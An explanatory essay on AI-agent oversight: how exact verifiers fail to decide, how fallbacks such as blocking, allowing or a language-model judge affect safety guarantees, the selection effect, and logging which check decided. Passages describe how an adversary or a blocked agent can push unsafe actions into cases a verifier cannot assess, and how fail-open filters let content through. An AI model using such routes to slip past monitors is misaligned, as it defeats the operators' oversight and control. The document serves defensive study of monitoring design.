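# What AI oversight should do when its strongest check cannot decide

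## High-assurance verifiers and the ways they fail to decide

AI agents are language-model systems that use software tools to issue refunds, change records, send messages and run code. Companies that deploy them usually run checks on proposed actions before the tools carry them out. Some checks are exact, such as a rule engine or a proof checker. Others are learned, such as a trained classifier or a language-model judge (a language model that grades or approves another system's output). An exact check is useful because it is almost never wrong when it labels an action "safe". But it often returns neither "safe" nor "unsafe", and then something else has to decide.

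Suppose an agent asks to open an internal web page for an employee, and the company uses Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine, to decide. The policy, an example from the engine's documentation, has two rules. One allows the request if a field called `admin` is true. The other allows it if the path starts with "users" followed by the requester's name. The request includes "admin" in a list of roles but has no field called `admin`, and its path is a bare slash, which has no parts to compare. Neither rule gets a value, so the result is "undefined", which doesn't establish whether the policy allows or forbids the request. A person who noticed "admin" among the roles might guess "allow", but that guess could be wrong.

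The documentation's remedy is one line, `default allow := false`, which turns every undefined result into a refusal. Engineers call this failing closed; letting the request through would be failing open. Whoever wrote the policy chose this default to handle missing information, and it adds no information about the request itself.

Some terms need exact meanings:

- A verifier is any procedure that takes a proposed action or output, plus some context, and returns a judgment on it. A high-assurance verifier is the most trustworthy one in a pipeline.
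- A verifier is sound if everything it calls safe is safe, relative to its written specification. It is complete if it recognises every safe case as safe.
- Coverage is the share of cases on which a check gives a verdict.
- "No verdict" means any outcome other than "safe" or "unsafe", whatever the cause. Abstention is narrower: a check deliberately gives no verdict because its evidence or confidence is too weak.
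- A fallback is the rule that settles a case on which the strongest check gave no verdict, for instance by blocking, by allowing, or by passing the case to a weaker judge or a person.

A checker that never returns "safe" is perfectly sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. Strictly speaking, only exact checks can be sound. *Position* (2026), which argues for using symbolic checkers on constraint problems, points out that soundness becomes probabilistic once a trained neural judge does the verifying.

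The fallback is separate from the verifier, even when a product ships the two together. In the code of *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks whether an agent could reverse its own action, a search produces the verdict and an interchangeable "decision policy" acts on it. When the search finds no way to reverse the action, one policy refuses the call, another asks the user to confirm, and a third only writes a log entry.

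### Why a sound verifier must leave some cases open

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So a checker of program behaviour that always finishes and is never wrong must return no verdict on some programs.

This problem doesn't arise in much of agent oversight, since comparing a refund with a limit always finishes. It arises when the proposed action is itself a program. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks each tool call against a policy in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, 13% of the calls that the guard stopped used tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands. Better rules would shrink that share, but they could never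 produce a checker of shell commands that is both sound and complete, because a shell command can launch any program.

Even when a procedure exists for answering a question, it can take too long to run. Many verifiers rely on an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The test harness in *Sequent-Prover* (2026) limits each solver call to 30 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory, and records the result as SAT (a solution exists), UNSAT (none does) or UNKNOWN. Some such limit is unavoidable when an agent is waiting for the result.

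A verifier may also be unable to decide because it lacks a rule or a fact, which more computation can't supply. For example, a policy may require the customer's consent to cancel a booking, but the call "cancel this booking" looks the same whether or not the customer agreed earlier. *PolicyGuard* (2026) argues formally that if identical calls need different decisions after different histories, a checker that can't see the history has an unavoidable error. Such a checker can either guess and sometimes be wrong, or remain sound by declining to decide.

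### Five causes

These failures can look the same to the calling program, which receives neither a yes nor a no. Distinguishing them is useful in practice because they require different changes to produce a verdict next time.

The question may be out of scope, meaning that the verifier lacks either a rule that covers it, as with the shell commands, or a fact that the rule needs, as with the web-page request. Running the same check again will not change the result. The policy's author has to add a missing rule, but a database lookup or a question to the user may be enough to supply a missing fact.

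A verifier can also run out of time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a very long answer with hundreds of interconnected claims. Each claim may be fine on its own, so the sensible response is to split the answer up, simplify the policy or allow more time.

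Ambiguous translation arises because solvers need input in formal logic, so a language model first has to translate people's English. The same AWS page gives the example "Can they take leave?", where it is unclear who "they" are. The person who wrote the question has to clarify it, because neither more time nor a new rule will help.

Low confidence looks similar, but the weakness lies in the checker. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), the paper behind the AWS service, gives the example of a visitor with $35.40 who asks whether he can enter a park. The chatbot replies that this is not enough. Three language models independently translate the exchange into logic. If two produce "entry not allowed" and one produces "entry allowed", the readings get confidence scores of 2/3 and 1/3, and the service accepts neither because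 its default setting requires full agreement. The chatbot's sentence was clear, but one translator got it wrong. Asking the visitor to rephrase would waste his time; a better translator, or a better description of the policy's variables, would address the fault. This cause best fits the word "abstention", because somebody chose the threshold.

The last cause is an outage. Sankar and colleagues also ran their guard on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where it stopped 1,702 calls. It stopped 1,613 of them on policy grounds, 17 because of malformed arguments, and 72 because of faults in the adapter, the component that reads the company's records for the guard. An adapter fault doesn't show whether the refund or rebooking was permissible, so an agent that treats it as a denial and tries some other action has no evidence that the first was forbidden. The right response is to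 retry or repair the service, with some default in force meanwhile.

### How real systems report a missing verdict

The AWS service has unusually detailed result types. First, several language models translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the chatbot asserted). Then an SMT solver compares them with the policy's rules. M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for a claim. The conditions in this table come from An and colleagues, and the advice comes from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

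| Result | Condition | Recommended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VALID | M and P entail C | Serve the answer; look for untranslated parts |
| INVALID | M and P entail not-C | Rewrite or block the answer |
| SATISFIABLE | M and P entail neither C nor not-C | Add the missing condition, ask the user, or serve with a caveat |
| IMPOSSIBLE | M contradicts P | Look for a contradiction in the input, then in the policy |
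| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Agreement between translations is below the threshold | Ask the user, or improve the variable descriptions |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds processing limits | Split the input or simplify the policy |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the input does not fit the policy's variables | Add variables, or filter off-topic content earlier |

Only the first two rows are verdicts on the claim. SATISFIABLE means the computation finished, but the known facts don't settle whether the claim is true. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS covers both unclear sentences and disagreement between translators, so an application has to read the competing translations to find out which problem occurred.

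When an answer contains several claims, the service reports the worst result, and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS ranks worse than INVALID. AWS leaves TOO_COMPLEX and NO_TRANSLATIONS out of the published ranking, so an application should check for those two separately.

An and colleagues tried the same response on each of these categories, letting a language model use the checker's feedback to rewrite each rejected answer for up to five rounds. This turned 68.8% of the SATISFIABLE answers into VALID ones, along with 40.0% of the untranslatable answers, 24.6% of the ambiguous ones and none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones. For ambiguous and untranslatable answers, they found it works better to revise the policy model, which often lacks a variable or has two that overlap in meaning.

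*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes an agent framework that starts each task with few tools and permissions and adds more when verification doesn't succeed. Its verifier returns a coarser verdict of PASS, FAIL or INDETERMINATE, with structured evidence. Any result other than PASS goes to a separate diagnosis step, which checks whether the shortfall lies in the model, the context, a tool, a permission, memory, resources, a time limit or a limit on interaction. If the diagnosis stays unresolved, or no safe expansion exists, the run ends with an unsuccessful or blocked result. On Babu's own benchmark, the diagnosis had a precision of 1.000 and a macro-F1 of 0.819, so it was right whenever it named a cause but missed some causes. PASS can come from an executable test or, for tasks without one, from an external evaluator under a fixed protocol, so it doesn't always carry the same assurance.

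Access-control engineers made some of these distinctions long before AI agents existed. OASIS's *XACML v4.0*, the current draft of an industry standard for access policies, defines four decisions: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate (the evaluation failed) and NotApplicable (no policy covers the request).

A system with only two values must assign undecided cases to one of them, and it may do so without anyone noticing. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a tool that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. In one version of its rules, a prohibition evaluates to "false" if the argument it reads is absent, so the prohibition never fires and the call goes through. Similarly, a rule might allow a call unless the account is frozen. If the record has no "frozen" field and the engine reads the gap as "false", then "not frozen" comes out true and the call is allowed. Sankar and colleagues guard against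 this by treating an evaluation error as different from "false" and admitting a call only if every relevant part of the rule evaluates without error.

### No evidence, conflicting evidence and wrong verdicts

The facts given don't settle whether the visitor with $35.40 can enter. He is a senior, it is low season, and with the ordinary senior discount his ticket costs $35.75 including tax. The park also sells credits at a reduced price, and if he buys some, the total falls to about $35.34. Nobody mentioned whether he does, so the service returns SATISFIABLE, along with one scenario in which he enters and one in which he doesn't.

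A verifier can also fail to decide because the rules conflict. An and colleagues tested an airline's refund policy with a passenger who had been denied boarding. One rule denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, another grants refunds to anyone denied boarding, and both applied to this passenger. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every claim, so a solver that checked only whether the rules and premises entail "he gets a refund" would confirm both that claim and its opposite. The service prevents this error by testing for IMPOSSIBLE before it tests for VALID. Unlike the visitor, who needs to supply one more fact, the passenger has supplied everything, so somebody has to fix the policy.

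Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, draw the same line for language-model judges, in an extended version of a 2025 paper. They ask the judge two separate questions about a statement: can you verify it, and can you refute it? Yes and no means true, and no and yes means false. Two yeses mean conflicting evidence and two noes mean none. The scheme follows the four-valued logic that Nuel Belnap proposed in the 1970s for computers with unreliable sources. (A further value covers timeouts and garbled replies. It never came up in 14,400 evaluations.)

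On 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a test of hard science questions, the larger judges returned "both" for 30.1% and "neither" for 11.0%. They decided the remaining 58.9%, compared with 100% for a judge that had to answer true or false, and macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights true and false statements equally) rose from 0.633 to 0.699. The comparison slightly favors the method, since its score counts only the cases it decided. The judges were also old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are out of date.

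The distinction between "both" and "neither" should hold up better over time, though which one a judge gives may depend as much on the judge as on the question. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the GPT models gave "both" 59.0% of the time and "neither" almost never, while the Claude models gave "both" 19.6% of the time and "neither" 30.4%. Allen and colleagues suggest fetching documents or rewording the statement when the judge has nothing to go on. They think rewording can't resolve a true conflict, so presumably an outside source has to.

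A confident wrong verdict is worse than any of these because it triggers no fallback. When An and colleagues put the park question to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both models wrongly called the chatbot's answer valid and gave plausible reasons. Exact checkers can also return confident wrong verdicts if the translation into logic is wrong. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reports on 3,000 translations from English into logic by language models. Of these, 1,288 were malformed, which does little harm because the solver can't parse them and returns nothing. Of the 1,712 it could parse, only 692 matched the reference. The other 1,020 were well-formed but had the wrong meaning, so a solver can reason from them without error and still reach a wrong verdict.

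How common this is depends heavily on the input. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a planning benchmark on which syntactic validity reached 96.1% while the best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports much better figures for a newer method, 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered datasets. But the paper found ambiguities and inconsistencies in the benchmark and filtered out 48.43% of its data, and ordinary policy documents are not filtered this way.

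The AWS service returned VALID for 179 of 1,689 decisions, and 10 of those were wrong. An and colleagues report this as 99.4% "soundness", defined as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. That is a useful operating figure, but it isn't soundness in the logical sense, and a service that never approved anything would score 100%. This one approved 14.9% of the answers it should have. Of its VALID results, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.6% of approvals from a panel of three language-model judges that had to agree. The solver itself is high-assurance, but the pipeline around it was only modestly more reliable than the judges on policies that no human had vetted. Human vetting appears to help a lot. After people corrected the formal version of one airline's policy, the service made no wrong approvals in 62 test cases.

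### Soundness is relative to a specification

Even with a perfect translation, a sound verdict establishes only that the action satisfies the rules as written. In an example from AWS's documentation, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the result can be VALID. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, but an application that reads only the overall result will miss it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states more generally that if the policy omits a required condition, enforcement at runtime "cannot recover the missing intent".

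Sankar and colleagues proved that LEANGUARD's decision procedure matches the formal meaning of its rules, but the proofs don't cover whether the rules match the company's written policy. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, yet two rules were still stricter than the policy, and those two accounted for 164 stopped calls. Cases where the rules are too lenient are harder to count. In one set of runs, a language-model judge flagged 88 episodes in which the guard had admitted every call. An audit found that some flags were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements that the formal policy left out. The guard also checks only tool calls, so it neither catches harmful advice in the text of a reply nor records a missing verdict for it.

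*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, concludes that formal guarantees hold only when the criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its dynamics accurately represent the task.

People are bad at reviewing rules as a safeguard unless they have help. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked participants to review changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy was 39% without help and 93% with a tool that describes in readable form which requests a policy allows.

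## What it means for a fallback to keep a safety property

A company installs a high-assurance verifier so that it can claim, for example, that no unsafe action runs. That claim covers everything the agent does, but the verifier's soundness covers only the actions it approved, so the claim also depends on what the fallback does with the rest. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the same point about automated fact-checkers: if one passes a statement it couldn't settle to a second decider, the two have to be judged by their combined results.

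### The composition formula

An unsafe action can get through the pipeline in two ways. Either the verifier wrongly approves it, or the verifier gives no verdict and the fallback approves it. The two can't both happen to the same action, so the probabilities add:

$$P(\text{unsafe action runs}) = P(\text{unsafe and verifier approves}) + P(\text{no verdict}) \times P(\text{unsafe and fallback approves} \mid \text{no verdict})$$

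The first term is the verifier's own wrong approvals. For a sound verifier, it is zero relative to the specification, but translation errors can make it positive in practice. In An and colleagues' test of the AWS service, it was about 0.6%.

The second term depends on how often the verifier gives no verdict, what share of the undecided actions are unsafe, and what share of those unsafe actions the fallback approves. The last share is the fallback's miss rate (the share of unsafe cases a check lets through), measured only on undecided cases.

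A fallback preserves a safety property if the property still holds for the whole pipeline once the fallback has settled every undecided case. How demanding this is depends on the property:

- An absolute guarantee is the claim that no unsafe action runs. Both terms have to be zero, whatever the inputs.
- A statistical bound is the claim that at most some share ε of all actions are unsafe and run. If the verifier's wrong approvals take up ε₁ of that allowance, the fallback's term can be at most ε − ε₁.
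- A better average means only that fewer unsafe actions run than under some alternative. It sets no limit on how many run.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, cut the share of runs that violated a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement in the average, but it doesn't let a company rule out a particular action. Hong and colleagues argue that exact checks can rule out violations of 74% of the requirements they analysed on three benchmarks, which leaves about a quarter to weaker methods.

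Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, distinguish the two stronger properties by what each requires. An independently verified mechanism stops bad plans however often the model produces them. Without one, a system can still bound the risk, but only by relying on estimates of the model's reliability.

The second term cannot exceed P(no verdict). If the verifier leaves only 0.1% of actions undecided, even a pipeline that lets all of them through adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of actions that are unsafe and run. A bad fallback therefore adds little risk as long as coverage stays high.

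The formula also counts only actions that pass through the checks, and no choice of fallback helps with actions that bypass them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for simulated military planning agents. In one experiment, three tools for placing records could cause a restricted effect without being checked against the rule that governed it.

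### What each fallback changes

| Fallback | Effect on the formula | Strongest property that can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the action | The fallback approves nothing, so the second term is zero | Absolute, if doing nothing is itself safe |
| Run a safe baseline instead | The second term becomes the chance that the baseline is unsafe | Absolute, if a proof or a sound check covers the baseline |
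| Get more evidence and check again | P(no verdict) falls | Absolute, if the evidence is true and the pipeline holds whatever stays undecided |
| Ask a second sound verifier | Its approvals add nothing to the second term | Absolute, if the pipeline holds whatever neither verifier decides |
| Ask a weaker judge | The second term scales with the judge's miss rate on undecided cases | Statistical, if someone has measured that rate |
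| Ask a human | The same, with the person's miss rate | Statistical, on the same condition |
| Allow the action | The miss rate is 1, so every unsafe undecided action runs | Statistical, if such actions are rare enough |

Gathering more evidence or asking a second verifier usually leaves some cases undecided, so these fallbacks need another one behind them. If the last fallback is "allow", the absolute guarantee is lost, however many sound checks came before it.

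A fallback can do something useful and still keep an absolute guarantee if its output must also pass a sound check. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a controller for batteries and power plants. An untrusted model drafts a sequence of actions. An exact verifier tests each action against hard limits, and the controller runs the longest opening stretch that passes both this test and a separate cost check. If even the first action fails, a trusted solver supplies a replacement, which the verifier must also approve before the controller runs it.

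Because every action is verified before it runs, the safety proof needs no assumption about the model. It does assume that the solver can find a safe replacement in every state the system can reach, which is plausible for a battery but much less so for, say, an agent answering a customer. One 12-billion-parameter model broke the limits in 98% of episodes when its actions ran directly, and in none when it ran inside the controller.

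Aircraft and robot engineers use a similar design, the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor hands control to a backup controller when the system nears an unsafe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes the usual version, where engineers verify the backup in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that the backup can also be unverified, as long as runtime checks vet its actions.

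A learned estimate can't replace the exact check here, even if it is very accurate, as Zhou and colleagues argue. Suppose an action is safe if its score reaches a threshold θ, and some unsafe action has a true score of θ − δ. If the estimate can be off by ε, and ε is larger than δ, it may put that action above the threshold and admit it. Better training makes ε smaller, so fewer unsafe actions have true scores within ε of θ, but the guarantee holds only if none do.

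### Ten thousand actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. A sound verifier decides 9,000 of them, blocking 60 unsafe actions and approving 8,940 safe ones. The 1,000 undecided actions include the remaining 40 unsafe ones and 960 safe ones.

For the weaker judge, we can use the error rates in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that approves a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Its false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases that a check blocks) was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

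| Fallback for the 1,000 undecided actions | Unsafe actions that run | Safe actions delayed or blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | 0 | 960 |
| Judge with a 17% miss rate | about 7 | about 4 |
| Allow | 40 | 0 |

Only holding keeps the absolute guarantee. If the company had instead promised that at most 10 in 10,000 actions would be both unsafe and run, using the judge would also meet that limit, while blocking hardly any safe actions. This is a strong argument for judges if the 17% is right. But that figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which would mean between 4 and 12 unsafe actions here.

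### The selection effect

A bigger problem is that the "about 7" depends on the judge's miss rate being the same for undecided actions as for unsafe actions in general. But the undecided actions aren't a random sample, because they are the ones a very good checker couldn't settle.

Suppose the judge misses 17 of the 100 unsafe actions overall, but 16 of those are among the undecided 40. Its miss rate is then 40% on undecided actions and under 2% on the others. The pipeline runs 16 unsafe actions, more than the promised maximum of 10. The judge alone would have run 17, so the verifier prevents only one more unsafe action, despite the work of writing formal rules.

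In general, adding a sound verifier in front of a judge prevents exactly the unsafe actions that the verifier decides and the judge would have missed. This number is small if the judge's misses are mostly cases the verifier can't decide. The judge's overall miss rate doesn't show whether they are, because 17% is compatible with anything from 0 to 17 misses among the undecided cases.

The cases the verifier can't decide may overlap with those the judge gets wrong, because both may lack the same fact, which is whether the user consented. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent. An exact rule that requires consent can't decide such a case either, unless someone has recorded the consent in a form the rule can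 read.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that applies rules first and leaves undecided cases to a language-model judge. The rules do well on threats with a fixed signature, such as a command that deletes a whole filesystem. They do badly when harmless and harmful actions look alike. For example, an agent might read a stored password to debug a program or to steal the password. Yang wrote extra rules to see whether more effort would help. Overall accuracy on held-out actions rose from 48% to 56%, but it didn't change in three categories that depend on intent.

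On the actions that the rules couldn't decide, Yang's judge started at 71% accuracy and reached 80% as it accumulated precedents. Rules and judge together scored 98.3% on a different test set, where the rules were already strong. Because the test sets differ, the gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of selection, but 98.3% is still far too high an estimate of the judge's accuracy on undecided actions.

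A fair evaluation of a fallback uses only undecided cases. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) reports a program-checking system's results on the 323 problems that its first, symbolic phase could not decide. The system solved 97.2% of them with the strongest language model and 53.3% in its weakest configuration. Including the problems that the symbolic phase had already solved would have made the two configurations look much closer.

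A benchmark can also hide the effect by accident. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a checker that catches invalid shell commands before an agent runs them. When the checker has no reliable list of a tool's options, it gives no verdict and admits the command. Extending this policy to one ambiguous type of option cut false alarms from 10.0% to 7.0%, and the checker still caught as many invalid commands. But none of the invalid commands in the benchmark used that type of option, as Althoubi notes, so the change could not have made the checker miss any of them. Real agents may well write invalid commands that do use it.

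The selection effect depends on why the verifier gave no verdict. An outage unrelated to the content of requests leaves something close to a random sample. If the verifier failed because one of its translators garbled a clear sentence, a judge that reads the original English may find the case easy. Undecided shell commands are probably more dangerous than the average action. It therefore makes sense to measure the judge separately for each cause.

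Measuring it takes deliberate effort because a system normally has outcome data only for the actions it lets through or checks. Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a random sample. If some cases are more likely to be sampled than others, each result should be weighted by the inverse of its case's chance of selection, so that the estimate represents all the cases. The sample also has to be large. In the example with 16 misses, the judge approves about 970 undecided actions, and an audit of 100 of these would find no unsafe action about one time in six.

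### When someone can influence which cases go undecided

The figure of 1,000 undecided actions assumes ordinary traffic. In the worst case, someone who wants an unsafe action to run can influence whether the verifier reaches a verdict on it. Then P(no verdict) and the share of unsafe actions among the undecided, both measured on ordinary traffic, no longer predict anything.

If all 100 unsafe actions in the example became undecided, allowing undecided actions would run all 100, and holding them would still run none. The judge would run 17 at its average miss rate, but it could run more, because someone who can choose which cases reach the judge may also be able to choose the ones it gets wrong. The verifier would stop none of these actions, so stopping them would depend entirely on the fallback. High coverage would no longer help, because the few undecided cases could include all the unsafe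 ones.

If the fallback keeps the absolute guarantee, the same pressure slows the system without making it less safe. Zhou and colleagues tested an adversary that knew the verifier, the cost estimate and the physics of the system, and re-planned at every step to cause as many violations as possible. It caused none, but the controller fell back on the trusted solver every time, which eliminated the speed advantage of using a model. That can still be a serious harm where timing is critical, and operators who face constant delays may be tempted to loosen the fallback.

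An agent that gets no answer for one action may try another route to the same goal and end up, without planning to evade the verifier, on one that the verifier can't assess. Althoubi explicitly assumes that the agent being checked makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around the check. That assumption makes admitting undecided commands much easier to defend.

### "A weaker judge is better than nothing"

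The usual argument for sending undecided cases to a language-model judge goes like this:

1. The verifier leaves some actions undecided, and something has to happen to them.
2. Without the judge, they would all run.
3. The judge stops some of the unsafe ones.
4. Adding the judge changes nothing else, such as how much the agent does or how closely people watch it.
5. So fewer unsafe actions run with the judge than without it.

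The conclusion follows, and the claim that judges stop some unsafe actions is usually true. *AgentTrust* (2026), an earlier paper on Yang's system, compared the system's rules alone with a version in which a judge also reviewed everything the rules hadn't blocked. Adding the judge cut the miss rate from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. The benefit can be small, though. In a 2023 experiment that Samani and Atkeson discuss, GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks and approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones, which is close to allowing everything. Current models are far better.

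Most of the disagreement is about what would happen to the undecided actions without the judge. Compared with allowing them, using the judge cuts the number of unsafe actions that go ahead from 40 to about 7, but compared with holding them, it raises that number from 0 to about 7.

The best defence is that holding often isn't a real option. In the example, holding delays 24 safe actions for every unsafe one it stops, and people will look for a way around that. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, pay less attention as prompts pile up, and can turn them off altogether. It considers the classifier, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement over no checks but "arguably a regression" from careful approval of every action, and says it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now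 the default in Claude Code*, the classifier has since become the default on several plans, so this trade-off now applies to many people who never chose it.

This defence seems right for ordinary coding on a developer's own machine, but it supports only the claim that results are better on average. A company that installed a verifier so it could say "no unsafe action runs" can no longer say that once a judge decides the cases the verifier can't. It can say that about 7 in 10,000 actions are unsafe and run, if it has measured the judge on those cases and nobody is steering actions towards them.

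The company can also treat actions differently depending on how much harm they could do. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that act on stored information, such as a shipping address that may be out of date. They prove that above some level of harm, even a favourable result from an imperfect check doesn't justify acting. In the 10,000-action example, about 0.7% of the undecided actions that the judge approves are unsafe. Running them is worthwhile only if the harm from an unsafe action is less than about 140 times the harm from holding an action. If the judge misses 16 unsafe actions instead of 7, the limit drops to about 60 times. The harm from losing a customer database is presumably well above both limits, while the harm from a badly formatted file is far below them.

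In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, a policy that ran every available check still let harmful actions through at a rate of 23.67%. Their gate, which could also decline to act, reduced this rate to 0%. It let 44% of actions proceed, compared with 63% under the first policy.

The assumption that nothing else changes is also doubtful, because teams usually add an automatic judge so that the agent can do more with less supervision. With a 17% miss rate, the judge would let through as many unsafe actions as "allow" did at the old volume if the agent took almost six times as many actions. With 16 misses in 40, two and a half times as many would be enough, so a team that adds a judge and then triples its agents' workload could end up with more unsafe actions than it started with.

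### Verdict provenance

All of these calculations require knowing which check settled each action. Verdict provenance is a record of which check decided, on what grounds, and what the earlier checks returned. Many logs contain only the final result.

With the 17% judge as fallback, the example's log would contain about 9,903 entries marked "passed". The verifier approved 8,940 of them and the judge about 963, including all 7 or so unsafe actions. If the log records which check approved each entry, an auditor can find the unsafe actions by reviewing only the judge's entries, rather than about ten times as many.

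If the verifier goes down completely and the judge decides all 10,000 actions, the number that pass drops from about 9,903 to about 9,877, which nobody would notice on a dashboard. The number of unsafe actions that run rises from 7 to 17.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) measures a related failure on a benchmark of credit-compliance cases. In 15.6% of cases, a source needed for the decision had not responded, so the correct outcome was to escalate. A pipeline that didn't track missing sources decided 55.1% of these cases anyway, which is more than 8% of all its cases. These decisions look like any others unless the log records which evidence was missing.

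Provenance also shows which component to fix. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines a fact-checker in which a language model judges a claim against retrieved passages and fixed rules then validate its verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it gave the verdict "supported". The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

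From the outside, this looks like an unsure model or a search that found too little. In one configuration, the fact-checker wrongly returned "not enough information" on 34 claims, and for 33 of them the model had all the evidence it needed. The model declined to decide in 15 of the 33, and the validation rules overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. A better model might help with the 15, but the 18 require checking the rules and how the model fills in its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues could distinguish the two groups only because they had stored the verdict before and after validation.

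Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, list what a record should contain when an agent pauses: the time, the blocked tool, the condition that was not met, the user's message, the recovery step and its outcome. Without such a record, a justified pause looks the same as a crash. A fallback that approves an action needs a record at least as detailed, because an agent that proceeds without one leaves no evidence of the information it lacked.

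The monitor that Kekatos and colleagues built records some of this in its verdict. Each of its components returns "satisfied", "violated", "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated", where "presumably" means that a heuristic made the judgment. The combined verdict is the worst of these, so a plain "satisfied" means that no heuristic was involved in the approval. Operators can choose whether the monitor refuses a "presumably violated" action or passes it to a person, but a "presumably satisfied" action runs under either setting. The heuristic in the researchers' tests was a fixed list of words with no measured error rate. The absolute guarantee therefore doesn't cover "presumably satisfied" actions, but the label makes it possible to find and count them.

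## Default verdicts: blocking, allowing or switching to a safe baseline

The simplest fallback is a fixed answer that ignores the details of the case. The system either fails closed, blocking or holding every undecided action, or fails open, letting every undecided action proceed. Several products use different defaults for different kinds of missing verdict.

### Denial by default

The standard argument for failing closed comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper about controlling access to shared computers. Under their principle of "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They reasoned that if an administrator forgets an entry in a list of what the system permits, the system turns away someone with a legitimate request, who complains, and the administrator fixes the list.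 If the system instead works from a list of what it forbids, a forgotten entry lets in someone who shouldn't be there, and in normal use nobody notices.

Anthropic publishes an example release gate for coding agents that follows this principle closely. The gate is a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before the agent acts. When the agent tries to release software to production, the script looks up a change ticket and allows the release only if someone has approved the ticket for that exact version. It denies any release that has no ticket or that targets an environment it has no rule for. If the program that reads the script's input fails, the script blocks the release. A separate setting makes Claude Code block the release if the script can't start or times out. On an ordinary Windows machine the script can't start, so Claude Code blocks every release there, which is inconvenient but obvious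 to the first person who tries one.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument depends on somebody complaining when a broken check blocks them. An AI agent often won't complain, because its developers want it to look for another route when a check stops it. A broken check that fails closed could therefore stay broken for some time while agents work around it, unless somebody counts how often it fails to return a verdict.

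### Defaults in current products

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs classifiers over prompts and responses to catch hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as it stood in April 2026, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response carries the usual success code, 200, with the warning in an error object in the `content_filter_results` field, whereas a prompt that the filter rejects gets an error code, 400. Microsoft tells developers to check for the error object, but an application that doesn't check will treat unfiltered text as filtered. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported seeing the error for four days, though a single complaint is weak evidence about how often this happens.

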